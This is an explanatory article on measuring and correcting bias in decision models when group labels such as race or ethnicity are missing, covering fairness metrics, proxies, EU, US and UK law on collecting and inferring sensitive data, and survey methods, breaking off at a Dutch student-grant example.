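# Measuring and correcting model bias when sensitive attributes cannot be collected

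## What bias measurement needs, and why the group labels are missing

Measuring a model's bias means comparing its decisions and errors across groups of people. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a course of treatment, and regulators often ask them to show that the results do not disadvantage people of one race, ethnicity, sex or religion. Characteristics like these, which discrimination law protects or privacy law restricts, are called sensitive attributes. The comparison requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations do not have this information. The law may forbid asking, people may decline to answer, or the organisation's lawyers may prefer not to have the answers on file. Researchers study how much bias an organisation can still measure and correct without them.

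### Rates and gaps

A bias measurement needs at most three values for each person: the model's output, the true outcome, and a group label, which is the recorded value of the sensitive attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of these three values, not on the model's inputs or inner workings. An outside auditor can therefore test a model without seeing how it works, but still needs the group labels.

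In an invented example, 200 people apply for loans, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The model approves or refuses each one, and the true outcome is whether that person would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model approves | 64 | 36 |
| Would repay, model refuses | 16 | 24 |
| Would default, model approves | 6 | 4 |
| Would default, model refuses | 14 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

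Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, that is, P(approve | A) = P(approve | B). Here the model approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B, so the disparity (the difference between groups in an outcome or error rate) is 30 percentage points.

Equalised odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. The true-positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the model approves, which is 80% in group A (64 of 80) and 60% in group B (36 of 60). The false-positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves, which is 30% in group A (6 of 20) and 10% in group B (4 of 40). Both gaps are 20 percentage points. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) uses the larger of the two gaps as a single measure.

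Worst-group performance is the model's lowest performance on any group. The model is right about 78 of the 100 people in group A (64 + 14) and 72 of the 100 in group B (36 + 36), so its worst-group accuracy is 72%, while its overall accuracy is 75%. Tomar points out that because worst-group performance is a minimum, two audits can report the same value even if the lowest-scoring group is different in each.

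These measures can disagree about the same model. A perfect predictor would approve exactly the 80 good borrowers in group A and the 60 in group B. It would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity, with a 20-point gap in approval rates. Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity because a perfect predictor can fail it, and added that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the approval percentages matched. A weakness of equalised odds is that it requires the true outcome, and a real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The table assumes these outcomes are known. Demographic parity needs only the decision and the group label.

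### What happens when the lender deletes the attribute

Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model's inputs does not fix bias, as the example of the 200 applicants shows. Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness", and *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) still lists it among the current definitions of fairness.

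Suppose the borrowers live in two districts. In group A, 80 live in the North and 20 in the South; in group B, 20 live in the North and 80 in the South. Each group's repayment rate is the same in both districts, 80% for A and 60% for B. Then 76 of the 100 people in the North would repay (64 from A and 12 from B), as would 64 of the 100 in the South (16 from A and 48 from B). Suppose also that the lender needs a 70% repayment rate to break even and switches to a model whose only input is the district. The model approves everyone in the North and refuses everyone in the South. It therefore approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a disparity of 60 points, even though it never received the group as an input. It also refuses 48 of the 60 people in group B who would have repaid.

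Deleting the group label narrowed the gap. With the label as an input, the same lender would have approved all of group A and none of group B, a gap of 100 points. But the gap cannot close while district is correlated with group and the lender decides by district.

The lender also can no longer notice this. Its files now hold districts, decisions and repayments, so it can calculate that the North repays at 76% and the South at 64%, which makes the policy look like ordinary prudence. It cannot calculate the 80% and 20% figures because they depend on the column it deleted.

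The district is a strong proxy, meaning information that someone can use to estimate a missing group label. Real models more often have many weak proxies. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. Many such signals in a browsing history can together identify someone's gender fairly well, though no single one can. A model trained without the gender attribute may then compute essentially the same function as one trained with it.

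How well the remaining fields reveal a removed attribute depends on the data. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) removed gender from a well-known set of Taiwanese credit records and tried to predict it from the other fields. The prediction reached an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, mainly using marital status, age and credit limit. That is a modest signal, but it came from fields that any lender would regard as routine. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) removed income from data on US unsecured consumer loans from 2007 to 2018 and examined the effect on error rates. Much of the gap in error rates between income bands came back through the interest rate, which reflects earlier human judgements about the borrower, and about 2.6 points remained through loan size and home ownership. The study could not test race or gender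 because the public data did not include them.

### Why nobody has the labels

Most of what researchers know about how practitioners handle this problem comes from interviews, and the two best-known studies are now dated. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 companies and surveyed 267 more. Of the survey respondents who got the question, 70% said that tools for auditing without individual demographics would be at least "very" useful. A few teams had tried using regional or organisational averages instead but soon gave up. One interviewee explained that a team may know a school's demographics and still not know that only the gifted pupils use its product. A team in automated hiring built a tool called the "SETHtimator" to guess sex and ethnicity from names and IP addresses, but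 found it buggy and decided against using it.

In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) asked 38 practitioners at 26 organisations, most of them in the US, what made it hard to measure bias. Nearly every company that gathered its own data had data on gender and age. Few companies outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had data on race, and most of those without it did not test for racial bias at all. One product manager heard the question "Where's race?" after every assessment.

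The law was only one of several reasons their interviewees gave. US lenders must collect demographic data for mortgages but are almost entirely barred from collecting it for other credit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing special categories of data, which include ethnic origin but not gender or age, unless an exception applies. Few interviewees thought the regulation made collection impossible. Interviewees described privacy teams that, when in doubt, defaulted to collecting no more than the product needs.

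Liability also discouraged companies from collecting the data. A company that measures a disparity and has no plan to fix it has produced evidence for a plaintiff, and several interviewees said that not collecting the data was safer. Others feared bad publicity. One said that a firm already in trouble over data could hardly start asking its users whether they were Black or white.

Some people also refuse to disclose sensitive attributes. An interviewee in US finance described response rates to optional surveys as incredibly low, and users of one social media platform were suspicious about what the company would stop showing them if they answered. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, give the example of a job applicant who withholds their gender when applying to a field dominated by the other sex. Such fears have some basis, since a few of the practitioners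 whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed doubted that their own employers would keep the data from being used for other purposes.

Some people also don't fit the categories on the form. "You only get six boxes for your race," said a product manager in hiring, referring to categories that date from the 1960s. But finer categories make each group smaller, eventually too small for its rates to be reliable. Five attributes with four options each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, too many for most test sets to include examples of each.

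*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people in and around US lending, the industry with the longest practice in testing for bias. Anti-discrimination law has applied there for about fifty years, and testing is routine. Lenders estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which gives the probability of each race or ethnicity from a borrower's surname and place of residence. Black, Bogen and colleagues argue that regulators' acceptance of BISG gave lenders a reason never to ask borrowers their race. Outside mortgages, lenders generally hold no self-reported race data. They have no comparable method for most other attributes, such as disability and national origin, and one engineer said that firms had little interest in finding one while regulators were content.

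Elsewhere, Boufaied and colleagues found inconsistent practice in 26 interviews across 23 countries, with fairness often giving way to deadlines and model performance. None of these samples is representative. Holstein and colleagues warned that theirs probably leaned towards people unusually keen to address bias. If anything, that makes the reported obstacles more significant, because even motivated people faced them.

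### Who holds the labels

"Missing" covers three different situations, and a method that suits one can be useless in another.

When nobody holds the labels, the organisation can estimate them from proxies. Alternatively, it can train the model to do better on whichever people it serves worst, without using named groups. One method is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit.

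Sometimes a minority of people have volunteered their group labels. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of 14% for teenage Meta users who share complete profiles, and their survey sorts correction methods by whether the labels are wholly or only partly absent. Partial labels are far more useful than none, but the volunteers are self-selected, which can bias the measurement. Suppose that in group B, half of the 40 approved applicants answer the lender's questionnaire, but only a quarter of the 60 refused applicants do. The lender then has answers from 20 approved and 15 refused people, and estimates the group's approval rate at 57% when it is 40%. If approved and refused applicants in group A answer at the same rate, the lender measures a disparity of 13 points instead of the true 30.

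Who volunteers also depends on how the organisation asks. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026, *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*) surveyed 833 European job seekers and found that they trusted research centres with their data more than they trusted commercial companies. The survey also found that people with strong privacy habits weighed a request differently from those already open to sharing.

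Sometimes another body has the labels, such as a statistics office, a client or a separate department. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes a bank that wants to audit its own model but may not have access to a complete dataset with both demographics and model features. The difficulty then is linking the labels to the decisions without compromising anyone's privacy. The other body can be within the same company. Many of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study let a compliance team see the group data, true or estimated, but kept it from the people who build the models. One engineer recalled that the builders could not see bad test results either, and were only told to change the model.

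### Measuring and correcting need labels at different moments

Measuring a disparity requires group labels only at evaluation, so the model never has to receive them. The labels can cover just a sample of people, as long as the sample is large enough and each label can be linked to the decision about that person. Measuring equalised odds also requires linking each label to the person's outcome.

Methods for correcting a model differ in when they need group labels, and some need them at more than one stage. Model selection requires the least group data. The developer trains many candidate models without it, then uses labels on a validation sample to pick the least unequal one. Some of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study worked this way, in a few cases building thousands of candidates and choosing among those within 1 or 2% of the best performance. Even with this method, enough bias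 checks can reveal demographic data indirectly, so one institution capped the number of times its modellers could query an automatic bias estimator.

Methods that reweight the training data (pre-processing) or add a fairness penalty during training (in-processing) typically need group labels on the training records, but the finished model can often run without them. Adjusting a finished model's outputs (post-processing) can require the most data. In Hardt and colleagues' version, the developer needs scores, outcomes and labels together to set a separate cut-off for each group, and then needs every new applicant's label at deployment. To raise group B's true-positive rate to 80% in the worked table, the lender would lower that group's cut-off until the model approved 48 of its 60 good borrowers, and would need to know each applicant's group to apply the right cut-off. US lenders mostly regard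 using separate cut-offs as disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) studied models that must predict without the sensitive attribute. They report that estimating the attribute and then correcting as if the estimate were true generally fails to achieve fairness. In their illustration, the gap between the groups' predictions remained after the correction.

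## What the law allows you to collect, infer and use

Before the lender in the worked table can measure and close the 30-point gap between groups A and B, it has to establish whether the law allows it to ask applicants for their race or ethnicity, to infer this from a name and address, and to use the information to change the model. Permission to do one of these does not imply permission to do the others. A US credit-card company generally may not ask applicants their race, may estimate it to test its model, and may not let it affect a decision. An EU lender may ask under strict conditions, but an estimate is subject to much the same restrictions as an applicant's own answer.

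### Special category data in the EU

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of special category data, with exceptions that include explicit consent and a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Consent is poorly suited to a bias test because an applicant who needs the loan may not feel free to refuse, and the people who agree may differ from those who don't. A lender that only wants to compare men with women does not need an exception, because sex is not special category data.

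Inferring ethnicity instead of collecting it does not avoid the prohibition. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, a Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration that named a partner could reveal the person's sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 1 August 2022 that publishing such a declaration counted as processing special category data. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, reads the ruling as covering any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". Wiggin, another law firm, explains that the court rejected a narrower reading partly because it would have treated some kinds of sensitive data differently from others.

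Two later judgments make it difficult for an organisation to argue that a probability produced by BISG or a similar method, such as a 70% chance of belonging to a group, reveals nothing. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer.

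A literal reading of these rulings could make every surname special category data, and employers would then need an Article 9 exception to run a payroll. Lawyers still disagree about where to draw the line, but an organisation that processes surnames to estimate ethnicity is processing special category data under any plausible interpretation.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

The GDPR contains no specific exception for bias testing, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act created one, but *It's complicated* (2025) noted that it covered only high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and recruitment. Only providers, the organisations that develop an AI system and put it on the market, could use the exception.

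The European Parliament and the Council of the EU replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The regulation also rewrites paragraphs 1 and 6 of Article 10 to refer to Article 4a(1). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation.

Article 4a(1) keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of those systems (the organisations that use them) and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. If a software company built the credit model in the worked table and a bank uses it, the company can rely on paragraph 1 and the bank on paragraph 2. Under paragraph 2, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

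Under both paragraphs the processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and the organisation must meet all six of these conditions.

| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What it would mean for the lender |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | It must consider alternatives before using real group labels |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | It keeps the labels under codes instead of names, and its systems block other uses |
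| (c) Strict, documented access controls and confidentiality duties | A few named analysts can open the file, and the lender logs each access |
| (d) No transmission to, or access by, other parties | The labels stay inside the organisation |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner | It cannot keep the labels indefinitely for future tests |
| (f) A written record of why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | It must be able to defend its reasoning to a regulator |

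Much depends on the word "effectively" in condition (a). An anonymous regional average would be less intrusive than individual labels, but a lender could not use it to find that the model approves 36 of 60 good borrowers in group B. The lender can fairly argue that such data would not be effective, though its case is weaker if it never tried anything else. It also cannot assume that BISG estimates count as the less intrusive "other data", because under the case law they are probably special category data too.

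The deletion rule makes monitoring harder. If the lender corrects the model in March, deletes the labels and retrains in September, it needs labels again to check whether the gap has returned. Keeping the old labels for an unrelated purpose would be worse. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of an employer that collects ethnicity data to correct a recruitment model and later uses it for marketing, which would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR.

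Article 4a permits testing but creates no general duty to test, as paragraph 2 states explicitly for everyone it covers. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty, under Article 10(2)(f) and (g), to examine their data for bias and address what they find. That duty will apply only from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For now, a provider may process ethnicity data to prepare for a duty that does not yet apply to it, but applicants remain free not to answer questions about their ethnicity.

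### The dispute over widening the exception

The European Parliament and Council of the EU argue that bias can arise outside the companies that build high-risk systems. A deployer can introduce it through the way it uses a system, and a tool that isn't on the high-risk list can still do harm. They give the example of risk scores for public permits and licences, which can shut some groups out of public services.

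The EU's data protection authorities accepted the principle in January 2026, when the proposal was still a draft. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor reasoned that undetected bias may put more people at risk than testing for it does, but they objected to the drafting. The Commission had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others, and the authorities asked for the stricter standard throughout. They also asked for examples of systems that would justify the extension, a limit to serious cases, and clarity about whether "may" implied a duty. The final text meets each request at least in part.

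Civil society groups opposed the extension itself. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, in *AI Omnibus* (2026), called it contrary to data minimisation, necessity and proportionality, and said that sensitive data is only one of many tools against algorithmic discrimination. Other tools do exist, but they are poor substitutes when testing whether two groups have different error rates. The group's objection is stronger on enforcement, because each organisation judges strict necessity for itself and writes down its reasons, which a regulator may never read. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* reported that Austria still found "strict necessity" too vague and that Portugal wanted a mandatory consultation with the data protection authority for each use, which Article 4a does not require.

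In 2026, the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported in *A view from Brussels* that the Commission and the Board were drafting joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act that would cover bias detection.

### Can an outside auditor see the labels?

Article 4a's permission covers providers and deployers, but not independent auditors. Condition (d) also bars providers and deployers from giving other parties access to the labels. A university team or campaign group therefore cannot obtain the labels under Article 4a, even if the lender is willing to share them.

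It is less clear whether a hired auditor may access the data. The GDPR distinguishes a "third party" from a processor, which handles data for another organisation and under its instructions. A lender could argue that an auditor working as its processor is not one of the "other parties" in condition (d). But the AI Act does not define "other parties", and the condition's ban on data being "otherwise accessed" by them is broad. An auditor who takes instructions from the lender is also less independent.

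It is safer for the auditor to supply the code and for the lender to run it on its own machines and share only the totals. For the worked table, these would be the eight counts. This fits recital 69 of the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which encourages technology that brings algorithms to the data. The auditor still has to trust that the lender ran the code on the right records. Encrypted computation can also produce the totals, but it is an open legal question whether exchanging encrypted labels counts as transmission under condition (d).

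Public bodies have somewhat better access. The EU's AI Office can appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises. National equality bodies can go through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in each country, to request documentation kept under the Act. Under Recital 68, notified bodies, which certify some high-risk systems, should also have access to high-quality datasets. But none of these provisions expressly overrides condition (d), and a lender that has corrected the bias may have deleted the labels before an equality body asks for them.

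The same condition affects organisations that hope to get labels from someone else. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* warned in 2021 that the original exception did not allow data brokers to collect sensitive data for others or sell it to them. Article 4a doesn't allow this either.

### The pending GDPR amendments

A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself, adding an exception for AI that is easy to confuse with Article 4a. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* identifies it as a new Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. As the Council of the EU describes the Commission's proposal, the exception would apply only where the organisation does not aim to process such data but some remains. The Council's presidency later suggested limiting it to "incidental and residual" processing. A bias test processes ethnicity data on purpose, so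 the exception would not cover it.

EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, and talks will start once the European Parliament has its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted a narrower one, which might have helped auditors who receive coded records and cannot identify the people in them.

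The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), criticizes another part of the Council's text, which would let companies rely on "legitimate interest" to process personal data for AI. This would give a lender the legal basis that the GDPR requires for processing any personal data, but the lender would still need an Article 9 exception to process data on ethnicity.

### US credit: asking, testing and the 2026 rule

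In the United States, the main obstacle to collecting data on race is an anti-discrimination rule. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The idea is that a loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's race cannot act on it. The main exception is mortgages to buy or refinance the borrower's main home. For these, the lender must ask for race, ethnicity and sex, and if an in-person applicant declines to answer, the lender must record them based on appearance or surname.

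Regulation B also allows a lender to ask applicants for sensitive attributes as part of a "self-test". The lender must tell applicants that answering is voluntary, that the purpose is to monitor compliance, and that federal law forbids discriminating based on their answer or refusal to answer. If the lender acts to correct any likely violation, the results are privileged, so regulators and plaintiffs cannot demand them.

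The privilege is narrow, so it seems to only partly address the fear of creating evidence for a plaintiff, which Andrus and colleagues heard from practitioners. It covers only information that the lender could not get from its existing records, so it can cover a survey of borrowers but not a statistical analysis of loan files. A lender also loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence.

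Estimating race is different from asking about it, and Regulation B does not forbid lenders from estimating race to test their compliance. Federal agencies have used such estimates too, most prominently against Ally Bank in 2013. But the regulation does forbid lenders from considering race in a credit decision, whether it is self-reported or estimated.

Lenders now have less legal reason to test for bias. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July 2026, that ended disparate-impact liability under Regulation B. Under the rule, a lender does not violate the regulation merely because its neutral model approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B. Deliberately choosing a variable as a stand-in for race is still disparate treatment.

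In its November 2025 proposal, the Bureau argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in housing law. Defenders of the old rule point to congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed an effects test. The Supreme Court has never settled the question for credit, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. So a borrower could still argue that the Act itself covers disparate impact. But the Act also protects lenders that follow a Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, which makes such a suit less attractive.

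Other laws still reach unequal results:

- **Housing.** The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), and the Act covers mortgages. An agency can rewrite its own housing regulations but cannot undo the Court's reading of the statute.
- **Employment.** Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and states.
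- **State law.** In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, after alleging that it had failed to test its underwriting models and that they disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that December.

### Insurance regulators and state privacy laws

Some state insurance regulators expect companies to infer race. In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft testing rule for life insurers. Under the draft, insurers would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity with a version of BISG that also uses the first name, then compare approvals and premiums after controlling for a short list of factors such as age and tobacco use. If they found a statistically significant gap in approvals of at least 5 percentage points, they would have to run further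 tests to find which variables caused it.

New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024 is guidance and prescribes no single method. Under it, insurers should check whether their models disproportionately affect protected groups, using data they already have or can reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods. An insurer that finds such an effect should look for a legitimate explanation and then for a less discriminatory alternative.

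State privacy laws, however, can restrict such inferences. Colorado's privacy rules generally require consent for "sensitive data inferences", which include conclusions about someone's racial or ethnic origin. Maryland's privacy law limits the processing of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, a hard test for a fairness audit to meet. Colorado largely exempts banks and insurers that fall under federal financial privacy law, so its insurance draft and its privacy rules can coexist. A retailer or housing platform may not be exempt, and should check before running its customers' names through BISG.

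### When does a correction become disparate treatment?

A lender may break the law by correcting a disparity it has measured. The legal risk is greatest when race affects the decision about an individual. For example, if a lender sets a lower cut-off for group B, two applicants with the same score can receive different decisions because of their race. Title VII expressly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, and Regulation B's ban on considering race has much the same effect in credit.

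Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that using race to improve a prediction is not always disparate treatment, though few lenders would want to test that argument in court. For example, if frequent changes of address predict default in one racial group but not in another, a model that includes race can avoid penalising people in the other group for moving often.

Using group labels only during training is harder to classify. The finished model never receives the applicant's race, so two people with identical files get the same decision, which defenders regard as equal treatment. Critics reply that the training can make the model favour features that correlate with race. In the two-district example, a fairness penalty could push the model to approve more people in the South, where 80 of the 100 applicants belong to group B. That would also help the 20 people from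 group A who live there, but not the 20 people from group B in the North. *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) demonstrated this problem with simulated hiring data, in which a model trained to help women did so partly by rewarding long hair, at the expense of women with short hair.

The leading case on changing a selection method because of its racial results is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. On a broad reading, any developer who rejects a model because of its racial results risks liability for disparate treatment. *Accountable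 Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) treats the case as a reason to build fairness in before deployment instead of revising decisions afterwards.

Pauline Kim, in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), argued that *Ricci v. DeStefano* does not prevent an employer from auditing a model and improving it for future applicants. New Haven's firefighters had studied for an announced exam before the city discarded the results, whereas future applicants are not entitled to be judged by last year's model. The Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. This seems the better reading, and it supports US lenders that choose the model with the least unequal outcomes from many race-blind ones.

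Recent decisions offer some support to both sides. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the use of race in university admissions, which strengthens the case against any correction that classifies individuals by race. A year later, it declined to review a ruling upholding a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions criteria, even though the school board had adopted them partly to increase diversity. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang had already warned that courts might strike down many fairness methods as racial classifications, and proposed tying the size of a correction to evidence of specific past discrimination.

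Under *Ricci*, the prospect of disparate-impact liability can justify a race-conscious change. If courts apply the same reasoning to credit, the Bureau's 2026 rule has removed the main federal justification for such changes by lenders outside the mortgage market, who would have to rely on state law instead.

EU law is similar in that Article 4a permits an organisation to process ethnicity data to correct bias, but does not make every correction lawful. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin, including in access to services, and leaves member states to decide whether to adopt positive measures that compensate for disadvantage. Setting a separate cut-off for each ethnic group would also require every new applicant's ethnicity label for as long as the model is in use, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the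 labels once the bias is corrected.

### The UK, and the three questions side by side

In the UK, Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation where this is necessary to review equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. This equality monitoring condition does not cover processing for decisions about a particular person, and people can object in writing. Under the Information Commissioner's guidance, a deliberate inference about ethnicity is special category data, so an estimate needs a condition too. A UK lender can therefore rely on this condition to measure the gap in the worked table, but not to apply a separate cut-off to each applicant.

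| | May you collect race or ethnicity? | May you infer it? | May you use it to change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Only under an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent or Article 4a | Deliberate inference needs an exception too | Article 4a covers the data processing; separate ethnic cut-offs risk unlawful discrimination |
| US credit, except mortgages | Generally no, except for a self-test | Yes for testing under Regulation B; some state privacy laws restrict it | Not in individual decisions; use in training is disputed; choosing among race-blind models is safer |
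| US home mortgages | The lender must ask | Yes for testing | As for other credit, but housing law still allows disparate-impact claims |
| US employment | Usually yes, through voluntary forms | Title VII does not forbid it for testing; state privacy laws vary | No adjusting of test scores or cut-offs by race; redesign for future applicants is safer |
| US insurance (Colorado and New York) | The draft and the circular rely on existing or inferred data | Colorado's draft would require it; New York's circular contemplates it | New York asks insurers to seek less discriminatory alternatives |
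| UK | Yes, for equality monitoring | Yes, under the same condition | Findings can inform a redesign; the monitoring condition excludes decisions about particular people |

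## Surveys, statistics offices, volunteer test sets and paired inputs

An organisation without group labels can often measure bias without guessing anyone's race. It can ask people directly, send its records to a body that already holds the labels, run the model on volunteers who have described themselves, or change the name on an application and see whether the decision changes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024) covers a similar range, from methods that need direct access to demographic data to ones that collect nothing new. All four methods avoid the errors of estimated labels, but only sending records to a body that holds the labels can cover everyone the model has been used on.

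### Asking people

In a voluntary survey, the lender writes to a random sample of applicants, explains that it wants to test its model for bias, and asks for their ethnicity. It stores the answers apart from the loan files, links the two by a code, and compares approval rates across ethnic groups among those who replied. LinkedIn, for example, has surveyed its members.

As the earlier example showed, a 30-point gap can look like 13 points if refused applicants in group B are less likely to reply.

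Survey statisticians try to correct for this by reweighting. The lender knows its decision on every applicant, including those who did not answer. If half of the approved applicants answered, it counts each approved respondent twice, and if a third of the refused applicants answered, it counts each refused respondent three times. The table applies these weights to the 200 applicants in two situations.

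| | Reply depends only on the decision | Refused applicants in group B are especially reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved who reply | 35 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Group A: refused who reply | 10 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Group B: approved who reply | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Group B: refused who reply | 20 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| All approved who reply | 55 of 110 | 55 of 110 |
| All refused who reply | 30 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
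| Gap before reweighting | 28 points | 13 points |
| Gap after reweighting | 30 points | 14 points |

Reweighting recovers the true gap in the first situation and barely helps in the second. It works only if, among people who received the same decision, both groups are equally likely to reply. The lender cannot check this, because it sees the same response rates (50% and 33%) in both situations. Knowing from a census that the two groups are equal in size would not help, since weights that also match the group totals still give a gap of 14 points.

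It is better for a lender to survey applicants before it decides, so that the decision cannot affect their answers, although applicants who expect a refusal may still decline to answer. The lender can also phone a random subset of the people who did not reply. If most of them then answer, they can represent the other people who did not reply.

People's willingness to share data also varies with the attribute. The *Demographic Data Study*, commissioned by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), surveyed 4,046 UK adults in December 2022 and January 2023. It found that 77% said they would not worry about giving demographic information in a job application, and 17% said they would. When respondents chose between randomly varied scenarios, they preferred sharing their age to sharing their ethnicity, and were less willing to share their disability status, sexuality or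 socio-economic status. A survey that works for age may therefore fail for disability. The questions were also hypothetical, and the very low response rates that one interviewee described to Andrus and colleagues suggest that fewer people share their data when the request is real.

Even if everyone replies honestly, small groups require large surveys. Suppose the minority is 5% of respondents, so that there are 19 people from the majority for each person from the minority, and the true approval rates are 70% and 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of minority respondents must be about

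n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.65 × 0.35 + (0.70 × 0.30)/19] / 0.05² ≈ 750.

The lender then needs about 15,000 respondents in all, which means 75,000 invitations if one person in five replies. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the minority's rate, so extra replies from the majority add little. If the two groups were the same size, about 2,750 respondents would be enough. Large gaps take far fewer respondents to detect, about 440 for the 30-point gap in the worked table. But a larger survey doesn't correct for selective response, so the estimate from 15,000 skewed replies would be precise but wrong.

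### The Dutch student-grant checks

An organization that already holds the group labels can compare the groups itself and return only totals. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, did this for DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants.

Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used an algorithm to help find those who falsely claimed to. Its simple rules gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. DUO's staff then went through the students in order of score and chose whom to investigate with a home visit.

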